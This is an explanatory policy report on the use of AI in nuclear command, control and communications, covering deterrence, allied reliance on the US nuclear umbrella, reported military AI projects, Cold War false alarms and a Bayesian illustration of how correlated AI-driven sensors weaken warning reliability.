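# AI in nuclear command, control and communications: risks to deterrence and the case for consulting allies

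## What are NC3, crisis stability and the nuclear umbrella?

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the set of people, sensors, networks and procedures through which a state detects a nuclear attack, decides how to respond and sends orders to its forces. Nine states have nuclear weapons: China, France, India, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Another 33 have none but rely on a nuclear-armed ally to deter attacks. The United States is now replacing much of its NC3. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) notes that this makes it more pressing to decide how artificial intelligence (AI) should be used in these systems. That decision matters to America's allies as well as its adversaries.

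The American NC3 system is large and old. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate of 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, and the Congressional Budget Office expects the Pentagon to spend $154 billion on sustaining and modernising them from 2025 through 2034. The system grew piecemeal from a line of Arctic radars that the United States and Canada began in the 1950s to watch for Soviet bombers, with layers added as new threats emerged. Other countries' systems differ and are mostly secret. In China, the term NC3 refers mainly to command-and-control software, according to *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025).

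### Authority and the systems that serve it

Nuclear command and control (NC2) is the exercise of authority over nuclear operations. In the United States, that authority belongs to the president. NC3, which people often confuse with NC2, is the equipment, facilities, procedures and staff that inform the president and carry the president's orders to the forces. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force general, describes NC2 as the ways and NC3 as the means. A state could therefore automate much of its NC3 and still leave the launch decision with one person.

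In the United States, the president alone decides whether to use nuclear weapons. The Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* traces this rule to a 1948 policy paper, which reserved the decision to use atomic weapons for the chief executive. The president can ask for advice but needs nobody's agreement, and neither Congress nor the military can overrule the order. Officers must in principle refuse an illegal order, but the Congressional Research Service suggests in its brief on launch authority that doubts about legality would more likely lead to consultation and a changed order than to a refusal. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025) explain in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* that Russia's system also serves a single decision-maker, while India and Pakistan have command authorities with several members, each authority under its country's prime minister.

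The Pentagon divides the work into five functions. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, list them:

- situation monitoring, which means collecting and assessing information on friendly and hostile forces;
- planning, or writing and revising the plans for using nuclear weapons;
- decision-making, the review and consultation that take place when leaders consider using or moving the weapons;
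- force direction, which covers carrying out an order to launch, stop or disable weapons, and preventing unauthorised use;
- force management, meaning the assignment, training, deployment and upkeep of the forces.

The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, an official statement of US nuclear policy, divides the functions of NC3 slightly differently and lists detection and warning separately (Hays 2026, *On the Precipice*). In a real crisis, the functions would overlap anyway.

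### From a warning to a weapon

Suppose that a long-range missile lifts off from Russia towards the United States. It needs around 30 minutes to arrive.

Infrared satellites detect the heat of a missile's engines within minutes of lift-off. Ground-based radars then track the missile through the middle of its flight. Some of these radars are in California, Alaska and Massachusetts, and others are on allied soil in Britain and Greenland. Software compares the data with preset thresholds, such as the strength of a heat signature or the shape of a trajectory, and raises an alert if the data exceed them. In the American system, an alert requires two independent sensors that work on different physical principles to register the threat, which the Pentagon calls "dual phenomenology". A false signal on a heat sensor, such as one caused by sunlight on high cloud, should not appear on radar.

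Warning staff and software then combine the reports to assess whether an attack is under way against North America, US forces or an ally. If it looks that way, the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon brings the president into a conference with the defense secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Strategic Command, which is in charge of US nuclear forces. According to Hays, early conferences assess the warning, a missile attack conference follows once the signs of a launch grow stronger, and an execution conference oversees the sending of orders. The military leaders tell the president what they believe is coming and explain the options. The president may also consult allies at this point, but the Pentagon's wording, "depending on the crisis situation", leaves that choice to the president.

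An aide who is always near the president carries a briefcase, the "football", which reportedly holds a book of prepared war plans. The president can pick one of these plans or, if there is time, ask Strategic Command for an alternative. To give the order, the president reads out personal codes from a card, the "biscuit", so that the officers receiving it know who is speaking.

The Pentagon and Strategic Command turn the decision into an emergency action message, a short encrypted order, and send it by several routes at once. Submarines receive it by very-low-frequency radio, which penetrates seawater, so they can stay hidden. Crews check the message against sealed codes they already hold, and two people have to confirm it and act on it together. Most US weapons also have an electronic lock, called a permissive action link, that opens only with the right code. Bombers can be recalled after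 take-off, but missiles can't be recalled after launch.

To respond before the warheads land, the United States has to complete all of these steps within the missile's flight time. A missile launched from a submarine near the coast might take only half as long to arrive as one launched from Russia. Some analysts estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to absorb the information and decide. Shanahan points out that leaders may have days or weeks in other scenarios. If a conventional war were going badly and a government were considering using a nuclear weapon first, intelligence and planning would matter more than the speed of the warning.

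### Always and never

NC3 must ensure that nuclear weapons always work when the president orders a launch, even if an enemy has already destroyed part of the network. It must also ensure that they never go off without that order, whether through accident, theft or the actions of a rogue officer. Specialists call these requirements positive and negative control, or together the "always/never" rule.

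A measure that serves one demand can easily damage the other. The electronic locks, for example, were meant to slow the process down, Hays writes, and they make an unauthorised launch much harder. But a crew that never receives the code cannot use its weapon. A backup launch route strengthens the "always" side, but it also gives the Air Force one more path to the missiles to protect from intruders. Eurasia Review's *Simulated Launch Tests Validate Land-Based U.S. Nuclear Deterrent* reports that in September 2026 US crews aboard an E-6B aircraft tested such a route by sending test commands to missile silos in Montana, to check that they could still launch if an enemy knocked out the control centres on the ground.

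Early warning involves the same trade-off. A system can raise an alarm when there is no attack (a false positive) or miss a real attack (a false negative). Officers guard against false positives by requiring confirmation from two kinds of sensor. But if an enemy blinded the satellites first, officers might not be able to confirm a real attack until very late. If they relied on a single sensor, they would lose less time but react to more false alarms.

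Britain has taken unusually strong measures to secure the "always" side. Its prime minister writes "letters of last resort" to tell the captains of its missile submarines what to do if they lose all communication with home. Hays found no public evidence that American submarines carry anything similar.

### Deterrence and crisis stability

The purpose of all this is deterrence, the strategy of preventing an attack by threatening the attacker with unacceptable damage in return. For that threat to be believable, the victim must still be able to carry it out after being attacked, which strategists call second-strike capability. This requires weapons that an enemy cannot find or destroy in one blow, above all submarines at sea, and communications that survive the attack. A submarine that cannot receive orders adds little to the threat unless its captain already has instructions, as British captains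 do.

Crisis stability means that no side in a crisis has an incentive to use nuclear weapons first. If two rivals keep all their missiles in silos and each can hit the other's, whoever fires first destroys most of the opposing force. This is dangerous even if neither government wants a war, because each has reason to fear that the other is about to fire first rather than risk losing its own missiles. If both put a good part of their missiles on submarines, they have much less to gain from firing first, because the other side would still be able to retaliate.

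Su and colleagues treat crisis stability as one half of "strategic stability", the other half being the absence of any incentive to build up nuclear forces. RAND's *Future C2 and Counter-C2 systems* (2026) defines strategic stability more broadly, as a condition in which no state believes that it can gain a decisive advantage through force. Belief matters because a government that wrongly thinks an enemy has located its submarines has the same reason to panic as one whose submarines are exposed.

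A state that fears losing its missiles in an attack can plan to launch them before they are hit. Launch on warning means launching after sensors report an attack but before the incoming warheads explode. US officials usually call this "launch under attack", but the terms are used inconsistently. Hays reserves that phrase for a response after the first detonations, and uses "ride out" for waiting until the attack is over. The United States deliberately keeps its intentions vague, and its plans include elements of all these approaches so that an adversary cannot count on any one of them.

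Critics of launch on warning say that the time pressure could start a war by accident, and they point to several false warnings that the United States received during the Cold War. They argue that if the president could not launch so quickly, there would be time to get better information. Defenders answer that the president can already choose to wait and is unlikely to mistake an ambiguous signal for an all-out attack. In their view, having both prompt and delayed options strengthens deterrence. Much of this disagreement is about how leaders would behave in those few minutes, and there is very little experience from which to judge.

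### The nuclear umbrella

Extended deterrence is a nuclear-armed state's threat to respond, if need be with nuclear weapons, to an attack on an ally. The state that makes the threat is the guarantor, and a non-nuclear ally that relies on it is an umbrella state. The policy began in Western Europe at the start of the Cold War, when the Soviet Union had far stronger conventional forces there and the United States threatened to answer an invasion with nuclear weapons. The United States later gave assurances to allies in Asia. One purpose was to remove their reasons for building their own nuclear weapons.

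Norwegian People's Aid's *Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor 2026* (2026), which supports a treaty ban on nuclear weapons, lists 33 umbrella states. Twenty-nine are covered through NATO, including Germany, Poland, Canada and Türkiye. Australia, Japan and South Korea have bilateral arrangements with the United States, and Belarus is an ally of Russia. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Extended Deterrence and Regional Nuclear Capabilities* (2026) mentions other countries with US defence commitments that may or may not include the nuclear guarantee, so it is not entirely clear which countries the umbrella covers.

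The United States is by far the most important guarantor, though not the only one in Europe. NATO describes the strategic nuclear forces of the United States, Britain and France as the "supreme guarantee" of its members' security. In March 2026, President Emmanuel Macron announced a French strategy of "forward deterrence" that includes cooperation with neighbouring countries. American policy on extended deterrence has become less explicit. The 2026 National Defense Strategy did not mention it and said allies would take primary responsibility for their own defence.

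Umbrella states can be closely involved without holding any launch authority. Several European allies fly aircraft that can carry American B61 bombs, but the United States keeps operational control of the bombs at NATO bases. The United States no longer stations nuclear weapons in Asia. Allies discuss nuclear policy with Washington in bodies such as NATO's Nuclear Planning Group. The Stockholm research institute SIPRI (2023) found that umbrella states tend to side with their guarantor on nuclear matters but have at times moved away from the common position.

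Assurance means convincing an ally that the guarantor will honour its promise and handle its weapons responsibly. The old question is whether an American president would risk San Francisco to save Tokyo. Bradley (2024), an analyst at Strategic Command, argues in *Preventing the Nuclear Jungle* that assuring an ally is harder than deterring an adversary. An adversary may hold back because it is unsure what Washington would do, but an ally does not want its survival to depend on a guess.

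### Rules, machine learning and language models

Computers have been part of NC3 from the start. In the 1950s an American air-defence network called SAGE processed radar data on large computers, and by the 1970s warning satellites used software to tell missile plumes from background clutter. The label "AI" can now cover three kinds of automation. Rule-based automation follows instructions that people wrote in advance. For example, warning software might raise an alert when a heat signature exceeds a set threshold, and an engineer can check the rule to see why. In machine learning, a program finds patterns in examples. It might learn from past satellite and radar data what normal activity looks like and flag anything unusual, though its developers may struggle to explain a particular result. A large language model (LLM) is a machine-learning model trained on vast amounts of text that can answer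 questions, summarise and recommend actions. A commander's staff might use one to condense intelligence reports and draft options. That would be decision support, meaning software that informs or advises a human who decides. Su and colleagues add that nuclear crises have been too rare to supply much training data for conventional machine learning, which pushes developers of decision support towards LLMs.

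## Where is AI used in NC3 today, and where could it go next?

*AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (Saltini, 2023) describes how the United States and the Soviet Union automated parts of early warning, missile guidance and the logistics of launch orders during the Cold War. Both countries found that the machines were prone to false alarms, so they kept officers to check the data. Much less is publicly known about machine learning in NC3, and almost nothing about large language models. Military leaders talk fairly openly about what they want AI to do but seldom name the systems that already use it, so it is easy to mistake their hopes for existing capabilities.

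### American plans and priorities

The analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp told War on the Rocks in June 2026 that nuclear AI is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. Some work continues, for example on using AI to protect NC3 from cyberattack. But the Pentagon is mostly adopting AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, and it used AI to support intelligence and planning in the war with Iran. Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms control official, gives a similar impression in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, saying that nuclear specialists wonder why they should take on AI when they already have to decide how many weapons the country needs and deal with delayed modernisation programmes.

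Old equipment also slows the adoption of AI. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) summarises a February 2025 workshop of 30 officials and specialists. The participants thought that much of the American system was too old to run AI in operations. They also knew of no US guidance for judging where AI belongs in NC3, or for comparing it with simpler upgrades. Since modernisation was still at an early stage, they saw a chance to settle these questions before engineers finalise the designs.

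Strategic Command has nevertheless become more open about its interest. Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, point out that the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review did not mention AI. In 2025 the command told Congress that it would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making" and would keep a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve before a system can act. Mishra and Reiner conclude that integration is gaining momentum. But the command also told Congress that it needed more data scientists and saw opportunities to "bridge the gap toward adopting AI/ML into the nuclear systems architecture", which suggests that much of the work remains to be done.

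Admiral Richard Correll, who took over Strategic Command in December 2025, distinguishes between using AI for the command's nuclear work and for its other work. In DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands generating war plans ‘faster and sooner’ with AI* (2026), Correll and the head of Transportation Command said their staffs increasingly use AI to plan routes and manage equipment. Correll promised to be "very deliberate" about which technology the command uses for strategic nuclear capabilities. Defense Daily's *STRATCOM* reports that in August 2026 he listed NC3 modernisation and the integration of AI among the Pentagon's current efforts. The two are happening at the same time, but this doesn't show that engineers are putting AI into the new NC3.

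For the United States, the public record on each function looks like this:

| Function | What AI would do | Public evidence | Benefit that advocates expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance and logistics | Predict breakdowns; plan repairs, routes and supplies | In use for military logistics; officers propose it for NC3 equipment | Fewer outages and safer weapons |
| Network defence | Flag intrusions and unusual traffic | Work under way, but details are secret | Earlier discovery of cyberattacks |
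| Message routing | Pick the fastest and safest path for an order | Proposal by a senior Air Force officer | Orders get through a damaged network |
| Sensor processing | Combine sensor data and discard false missile tracks | Rule-based software in service; machine learning in use at one command and in development elsewhere | A fuller picture, sooner |
| Attack assessment | Work out what a missile is and who fired it | Pentagon call for prototypes in 2026; nuclear use is an inference | More time for leaders |
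| Decision support | Summarise intelligence, report on forces, prepare options | Tools in development in 2024 | Options in minutes instead of hours |
| Targeting | Find targets and improve accuracy | In use in conventional war; nuclear use only under discussion | Quicker and more precise strikes |
| Force direction | Verify orders and speed them to crews | Older automation; newer AI only under discussion | Faster delivery of genuine orders |

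### Maintenance, networks and messages

Maintenance is the least controversial use. A machine-learning program compares readings from a radar or a radio relay with records of past failures to predict which part is likely to break next. The specialists at the workshop saw little risk in this and thought it could make the weapons themselves safer. At a 2025 symposium, Colonel Ryan Rose of the Space Force said such tools could also help plan upgrades and prevent unexpected interruptions, according to TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal* (2025). This would be useful in a network with parts from several decades, where a failed relay at the wrong moment could delay an order. A false prediction would usually lead to nothing worse than a needless repair. A missed fault is more serious, but technicians could still catch it in an ordinary inspection if the military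 continues to carry those out.

General Randall Reed of Transportation Command told DefenseScoop that the command's staff already use AI in logistics. It helps them predict when weather or rough seas will slow a shipment or force a change of route. They also use it to generate options for moving forces, including those that Strategic Command needs for its missions. This planning relates to the nuclear forces, but Reed did not describe it as part of NC3.

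Network defence matters more directly to nuclear command, because an intruder who could block or forge messages would threaten both halves of the always/never rule. Defensive software alerts staff to unusual traffic. Scharre and Depp confirm that the Pentagon is working on this for NC3, but they do not identify the networks or the software, and Rose mentioned cybersecurity at the symposium only in passing. The software would probably help defenders notice an attack sooner. However, attackers have AI too, and the Federation of American Scientists warns that an attacker can tamper with the data from which such software learns, so the software itself needs protection.

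Major General Ty Neuman of Global Strike Command, which runs the Air Force's nuclear bombers and missiles, proposed using AI to route messages. He told the symposium that in a war, signals would be "going in 100 different directions" and a human operator could not tell which paths an enemy had compromised. He said AI should therefore find the fastest and most secure path from the president to the crew. Workshop participants added that AI could verify who sent a message and might one day keep links working despite enemy jamming. General Anthony Cotton, Correll's predecessor, also saw value in AI for secure communications.

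Saltini considers routing one of the safer uses, since a glitch there would do less harm than one in strategic decision-making. That seems right as long as the military keeps sending each order by several routes at once. An AI that only adds a route to the others can do little damage, but if it replaced them with the single route it rated best, one bad choice could stop an order from arriving.

### From sensor readings to an assessed attack

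Automation is best established in early warning, where rule-based software raises alerts. The United States also uses rule-based AI to combine data from several command centres and is "likely exploring" machine learning, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

Two projects show what machine learning could add. NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air-defence command, has a system called Pathfinder that combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors. The data previously sat in separate systems, so nobody could view it all together. Mishra and Reiner base this account on a 2021 news report, so it includes little about how far NORAD has developed the system since. In 2024, Northrop Grumman was developing software for the Space Force that, according to Agahi, uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is likely to be a missile,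 so that operators can spend less time on false tracks. Agahi also suggests using AI to recognise when a faulty sensor has caused an alarm. Whether any of this would make warnings more reliable depends largely on how the software handles signals unlike those in its training data.

The Defense Innovation Unit's *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* is the most concrete American plan from 2026. The unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, gave companies until 24 September to propose software that would combine radar, satellite imagery, live video and classified intelligence reports into one constantly updated picture of missile and space threats. The software must show new data within five seconds of receiving it, and preferably within two. It should tell apart objects that fly close together, which existing tools struggle to do. The unit also wants the software to attribute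 events to particular actors or weapons more quickly, give each alert a confidence score, and show its reasoning and where its data came from.

Attribution moves the software from sensor processing into attack assessment. To detect a missile, a system only has to recognise a hot object that is climbing. An attack assessment also has to establish who launched it, what it is aimed at and whether more are coming. The unit wants the results displayed to human operators and also fed directly to other machines, which would "drive automated command-and-control" workflows. Some alerts could go to an analyst for checking first, and others could trigger an automated process.

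The unit's call does not mention NC3. Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) connects the project with missile defence, where operators have very little time to decide which incoming weapons to target with their scarce interceptors. Agahi treats it as an example of how the military is exploring AI for early warning. That inference is reasonable, because the satellites and radars that track missiles for missile defence can also inform a nuclear warning. But the call shows what the Pentagon wants to buy, and does not establish that nuclear warning officers will use it.

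Advocates say faster assessment would leave the president more time to think. The workshop participants were interested in this but divided about the risks. Some pointed out that quicker analysis might instead encourage quicker decisions. Others noted that a government can also gain time without AI, such as by changing its nuclear doctrine, and nobody seemed to have compared the options.

### Advice, targets and orders

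In October 2024, Cotton said that Strategic Command was developing "AI-enabled, human-led" decision support tools to help leaders respond to complex situations at short notice. A month later, Cotton gave the example of a president asking for a particular military option. The command might need a couple of hours to work out how to carry it out, and Cotton would rather return with options in a couple of minutes. AI could also speed up intelligence products and reports on the state of the forces. Cotton insisted that the command did not have, and never would have, anything like the computer that nearly starts a nuclear war in the 1983 film *WarGames*.

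The example fits a slow crisis better than a surprise attack. A missile with a 30-minute flight time would leave no time to spend two hours preparing an option, so the president would probably choose from the prepared plans. AI would help most when a war was already under way and none of those plans suited the situation. It would then shape the options themselves, and the workshop participants put planning, targeting and decision support in their higher-risk group. They observed that an AI planner would need a lot of accurate data about an adversary's forces, geography and likely threats, and that theories about the adversary would be a poor substitute.

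It is unclear whether any American NC3 system uses a language model. The workshop participants thought training, simulations and war games around NC3 might be ready for such models sooner, but added that these uses also carry poorly understood risks.

Targeting includes both finding things to hit and getting a weapon to them at the right speed and height. Saltini found that official American documents mention better targeting as a use for AI, and that some outside experts hope AI will make delivery more reliable. The use of AI for targeting has gone much further in conventional war. Agahi reports that the US military used AI to identify potential targets in Iran in 2026, which greatly shortened the process. The Iranian campaign does not show that the same tools help select nuclear targets. If they did, and could find a rival's mobile missiles, they would affect that rival's confidence in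 its second-strike capability.

The evidence is thinnest for force direction. Experts in Saltini's survey expect AI to speed up the transmission of orders, and software that verifies messages would be useful here too. Lieutenant General Andrew Gebara, a senior Air Force officer for nuclear matters, told the 2025 symposium that the president would always make the decision to use a nuclear weapon. His assurance leaves open how much software may do before the president decides, or between that decision and the order reaching the launch crew.

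### Russia, China, Britain and France

Most of what follows about the other four states comes from Saltini's 2023 study for the European Leadership Network, a think tank. Saltini commissioned specialists to survey what officials and experts in each country had written, then brought experts together for two workshops. The study's table records where people saw a use for AI, so an entry under "early warning" does not mean that a state has put AI into its early-warning system. Some of the official documents concern military AI in general, so their connection to nuclear weapons is an inference. The study is also three years old and does not cover what these states have installed since.

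The table has no official sources on Russia. Russian experts write that the armed forces already use AI to guard sites and patrol routes and to support daily operations and combat management. They also discuss AI that would help plan retaliation or pass on launch orders semi-automatically. These uses would be separate from Perimeter, the older Soviet system for automated retaliation. Some Russian analysts want AI throughout the command structure instead of in isolated tasks, while others worry that even limited use could damage crisis stability.

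Chinese officials have named early warning, command decisions and missile guidance as areas to improve, but they had not directly addressed AI in nuclear weapons systems when Saltini wrote. Chinese analysts were interested in using AI for early warning and for predicting where an enemy would deploy nuclear weapons, but thought the technology was too immature to support nuclear decisions. Saltini notes that some Western governments and analysts suspect China of moving towards launch on warning. Such a move would make fast, accurate warning more valuable to China, and might make AI more valuable too. This is a guess based on strategy, not on any known Chinese programme. Such guesses can influence policy even when they are wrong, and the Federation of American Scientists observes that China and the United States each assume the other is pursuing nuclear AI.

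The British government saw uses for AI in combining data, recognising objects and supporting decisions, but had not explicitly linked AI to nuclear weapons beyond promising to keep humans in control. Britain always keeps a submarine at sea, and Saltini infers from this that AI could be useful for communicating with it securely.

French officials discuss AI for early warning, cyber defence and resilient networks, again without much reference to the nuclear forces. Saltini suggests this is because the French consider the technology too immature and because their debate about deterrence is conservative. The resilience measures she lists for the French armed forces include the ability to keep operating without AI in an extreme situation, which is a sensible requirement for any nuclear command.

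### How AI outside NC3 reaches nuclear decisions

A nuclear command can come to depend on AI used by other agencies, even if it installs none itself. Strategic Command relies on data from the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to GovCIO's *Stratcom Commander*, and the Pentagon is adopting AI for intelligence analysis. Suppose an analyst's software ranks thousands of reports from a tense week. It gives a high rank to satellite images of missile trucks leaving a Russian base and a low rank to a note that Russia had announced an exercise. The warning officers who later read the summary may not use AI themselves, but the software has influenced what they know. This chain is an inference from two reported facts, since neither source describes a particular AI product reaching the nuclear command.

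The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* argues more broadly that AI on defence networks increasingly determines which data count and how commanders see their options. Correll's staff may be an example. Reed told DefenseScoop that AI lets Transportation Command give Correll options sooner, which speeds up Strategic Command's planning.

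AI could also enter NC3 through shared equipment. The Federation of American Scientists expects the next generation of NC3 to be more closely integrated with conventional command systems, and it warns that a model built for conventional forces could be used for a nuclear purpose that nobody tested it for. AI might also enter by default, as ordinary computing comes to rely on it for basic functions. Some of this infrastructure is outside military control. RAND notes that civilians own much of the computing and telecommunications equipment that modern command depends on.

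Missile defence may also become part of this route. Space Systems Command, which buys equipment for the Space Force, says that American missile defences and tracking satellites "must be integrated with Artificial Intelligence". In late 2025 and early 2026 it awarded 20 agreements to 12 companies for space-based interceptors. If officers used tracks from these defences to confirm a nuclear warning, any AI errors in those tracks would carry over into the confirmation.

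The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* focuses on what happens before a launch. It describes Rhombus Power, which has a $200 million Air Force contract for an AI platform that supports strategic decisions. The company's software reportedly made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which 25,000 were accurate. That 78 percent accuracy rate means little unless we know how difficult the predictions were. Rhombus has also reportedly tracked North Korean missile launches for an unnamed government client. Based on this tracking, the article suggests that such software could support "left of launch" operations, in which a state uses sabotage, cyberattacks or air strikes to stop enemy missiles before they take off.

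The magazine builds its case from contracts and public statements, and does not show that the Air Force uses the software this way. Rhombus, by contrast, says it helped calm a confrontation between India and Pakistan by showing that activity at Pakistani bases was not nuclear preparation, though someone might have mistaken it for that. So conventional intelligence tools could either raise a false alarm or prevent one, long before anyone in NC3 sees a missile on a screen.

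An adversary's use of AI could put pressure on an American president even if the United States kept AI out of its own NC3 entirely. In an August 2026 speech reported in Eurasia Review's *USSTRATCOM Commander*, Correll warned that AI may help adversaries strengthen cyberattacks and find targets faster, which would leave commanders less time to decide and increase the risk of escalation.

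## Does AI make nuclear early warning more or less reliable?

AI would make early warning more reliable if it distinguished missiles from other hot or fast-moving objects better than today's software does, but less reliable if sensors that are supposed to check one another came to rely on the same model. Public accounts of the military's AI projects give no error rates, so both sides of the argument draw on past false alarms, probability theory and experience with machine learning elsewhere.

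### How a signal becomes an alarm

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as "missile" and "something else". *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, by US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), describes how the American warning system did a simple version of this by comparing the infrared signal of a suspected missile with signals from earlier Soviet launches. A machine-learning classifier learns from past examples how much weight to give each measurement, such as brightness, speed or altitude. It then combines the measurements of each new signal into a score, say from 0 to 1. If the score exceeds a threshold, the system raises an alarm.

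Some missiles look faint and some clouds look very bright, so their scores overlap. Suppose a real missile scores 0.6 and sunlight on a cloud scores 0.7. With the threshold at 0.8, the system ignores both, so the missile is a false negative. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 catches the missile but also flags the cloud, which is a false positive. No threshold gets both right, because the cloud scores higher than the missile. Advocates of machine learning hope for a better classifier that might score the missile above the cloud.

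The United States chose to make its sensors sensitive and have officers sort through the results. In 1979, according to Hart and Goldwater, the command posts held 1,544 routine conferences about events that were neither threatening nor ambiguous launches, and 78 conferences about possible threats to North America. Only four events in 1979 and 1980 led to the next stage, a "threat assessment conference" with more senior officials. None led to the final stage, which would have included the president.

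In one of the four incidents, in March 1980, Soviet forces fired four submarine missiles from near the Kuril Islands as part of their training, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by GAO, Congress's auditors. One missile's projected path seemed to reach the United States. The sensors had correctly detected a launch, but officers still had to work out whether it was an attack.

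### Three false alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command, which ran the US bombers and land-based missiles, falsely showed a large Soviet attack. According to declassified documents in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), staff were testing software that simulated an attack, and its output somehow crossed into the live warning display. Newspapers had reported instead that someone loaded a training tape by mistake. NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the exact failure.

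Ten fighters took off, and the president's emergency command aircraft took off without him. Robert Gates, a former White House official, recalled that the national security adviser was a minute away from phoning President Carter when an aide reported that other warning systems had detected no launches. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* confirms that neither the radars nor the satellites showed an attack. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, officers were sceptical from the start because relations with Moscow were fairly calm at the time.

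The next serious alarm came on 3 June 1980. Strategic Air Command's display showed two submarine-launched missiles and, eighteen seconds later, 200. Investigators blamed a 46-cent chip in the equipment that sent messages from NORAD to the other command posts. To check that the lines worked, NORAD constantly sent messages in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros in place of the number of missiles. The chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. But the defense secretary told Carter that NORAD could not get the suspected chip to fail again in tests, and Podvig (2023), in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*, points out that random twos do not explain a display of 9,000 missiles a few days earlier.

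Officers concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not change as they would in an attack, and different command posts were receiving different figures. Even so, bomber crews started their engines and an airborne command post took off in the Pacific. According to Podvig's reconstruction, NORAD gave an all-clear about three minutes into the incident, which lasted another half an hour. On 6 June NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault. The false warning reappeared, and bomber crews started their engines again.

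The Soviet false alarm began shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, when a new satellite system reported the launch of an American missile and then four more. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) suggests that sunlight caused it. Near the autumn equinox, the sun, the satellite and a missile field in Montana lined up so that high clouds could reflect sunlight towards the satellite. The designers had chosen a shallow viewing angle to keep sunlight out of the sensors, but that night the angle made the reflection stronger. Forden and colleagues worked this out from the geometry and call it a guess.

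Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported the alarm as false. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green note in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) that the system had given the attack its "highest" confidence, while Petrov put the odds that it was real at 50/50. He reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with just five missiles. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* mentions two other clues: Petrov distrusted the new satellites, and the ground radars showed nothing unusual.

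Popular accounts probably overstate Petrov's role when they credit him with preventing a nuclear war. According to *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025), Soviet procedure was to wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before ordering a launch, and higher command centres would also have had a chance to assess the alarm. A country that planned to launch on warning would have had less protection from the same mistake.

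### How much an alarm proves

Suppose that a sensor detects 99% of attacks and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of giving a false alarm on a day without an attack. These figures, like all the others in this example, are illustrative. It is tempting to conclude that an alarm is almost certainly real. In fact the answer depends heavily on how likely an attack was before the alarm sounded, which statisticians call the prior. Bayes' theorem gives the formula:

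**P(attack | alarm) = (p × d) ÷ [(p × d) + (1 − p) × f]**

Here *p* is the prior chance of an attack on a given day, *d* is the share of attacks that the sensor detects, and *f* is the daily chance of a false alarm. The numerator is the chance of a real alarm, and the denominator is the chance of any alarm.

In a calm period, *p* might be one in a million. Over a million days there would be one attack, which the sensor would almost certainly detect, and about 100 false alarms, so an alarm would have only about a 1% chance of being real. In a severe crisis, *p* might be 1 in 1,000. A million such days would produce about 990 real alarms and 100 false ones, so an alarm from the same sensor would have about a 91% chance of being real.

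Now take the calm period again and add a second sensor that also detects 99% of attacks. If *r* is the chance that the second sensor gives a false alarm when the first one has, and the sensors miss attacks independently of each other, the formula becomes:

**P(attack | two alarms) = (p × d²) ÷ [(p × d²) + (1 − p) × f × r]**

If the false alarms are independent, *r* is the second sensor's false-alarm rate, 1 in 10,000, and two alarms mean about a 99% chance of an attack. But if both sensors use the same AI model, and the second repeats the first one's false alarm half the time, *r* is 1/2 and the chance of an attack is only about 2%.

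| Alarms (illustrative figures) | Prior chance of attack that day | Chance that the attack is real |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1 in a million | About 1% |
| One sensor | 1 in 1,000 | About 91% |
| Two sensors, independent false alarms | 1 in a million | About 99% |
| Two sensors, second repeats half of the first one's false alarms | 1 in a million | About 2% |

Even a small overlap in the sensors' false alarms makes two alarms less reliable evidence of an attack. If the second sensor repeated only one in a hundred of the first's false alarms, two alarms would mean about a 50% chance of an attack. Requiring both alarms would also miss about 2% of attacks.

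The prior is the least certain number in the calculation, because nobody can measure the chance of a nuclear attack tomorrow. Officers still use one, at least implicitly. In November 1979 the prior was low because relations were calm. In 1983 relations were very tense, which would have raised it, but Petrov also considered what an attack would look like and decided that five missiles did not fit.

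A crisis could also raise the false-alarm rate, because forces move, states hold exercises and test missiles, and sensors pick up more activity that is hard to interpret. If the daily false-alarm rate rose to 1 in 100 while the prior probability of an attack was 1 in 1,000, a single alarm would have only a 9% chance of being real. An officer who relied on the 91% figure would greatly overestimate the chance of an attack.

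### Different sensors, one model

A common-mode failure is one fault that makes several supposedly independent systems fail together. The American rule that two types of sensor must confirm an attack guards against this. AI could weaken that safeguard even if the rule stayed in place. A model that combines data from both sensors might classify a faint radar echo as a missile because the satellite data already indicated one. If the satellite data were wrong, officers would see two apparently independent confirmations that both resulted from the same error.

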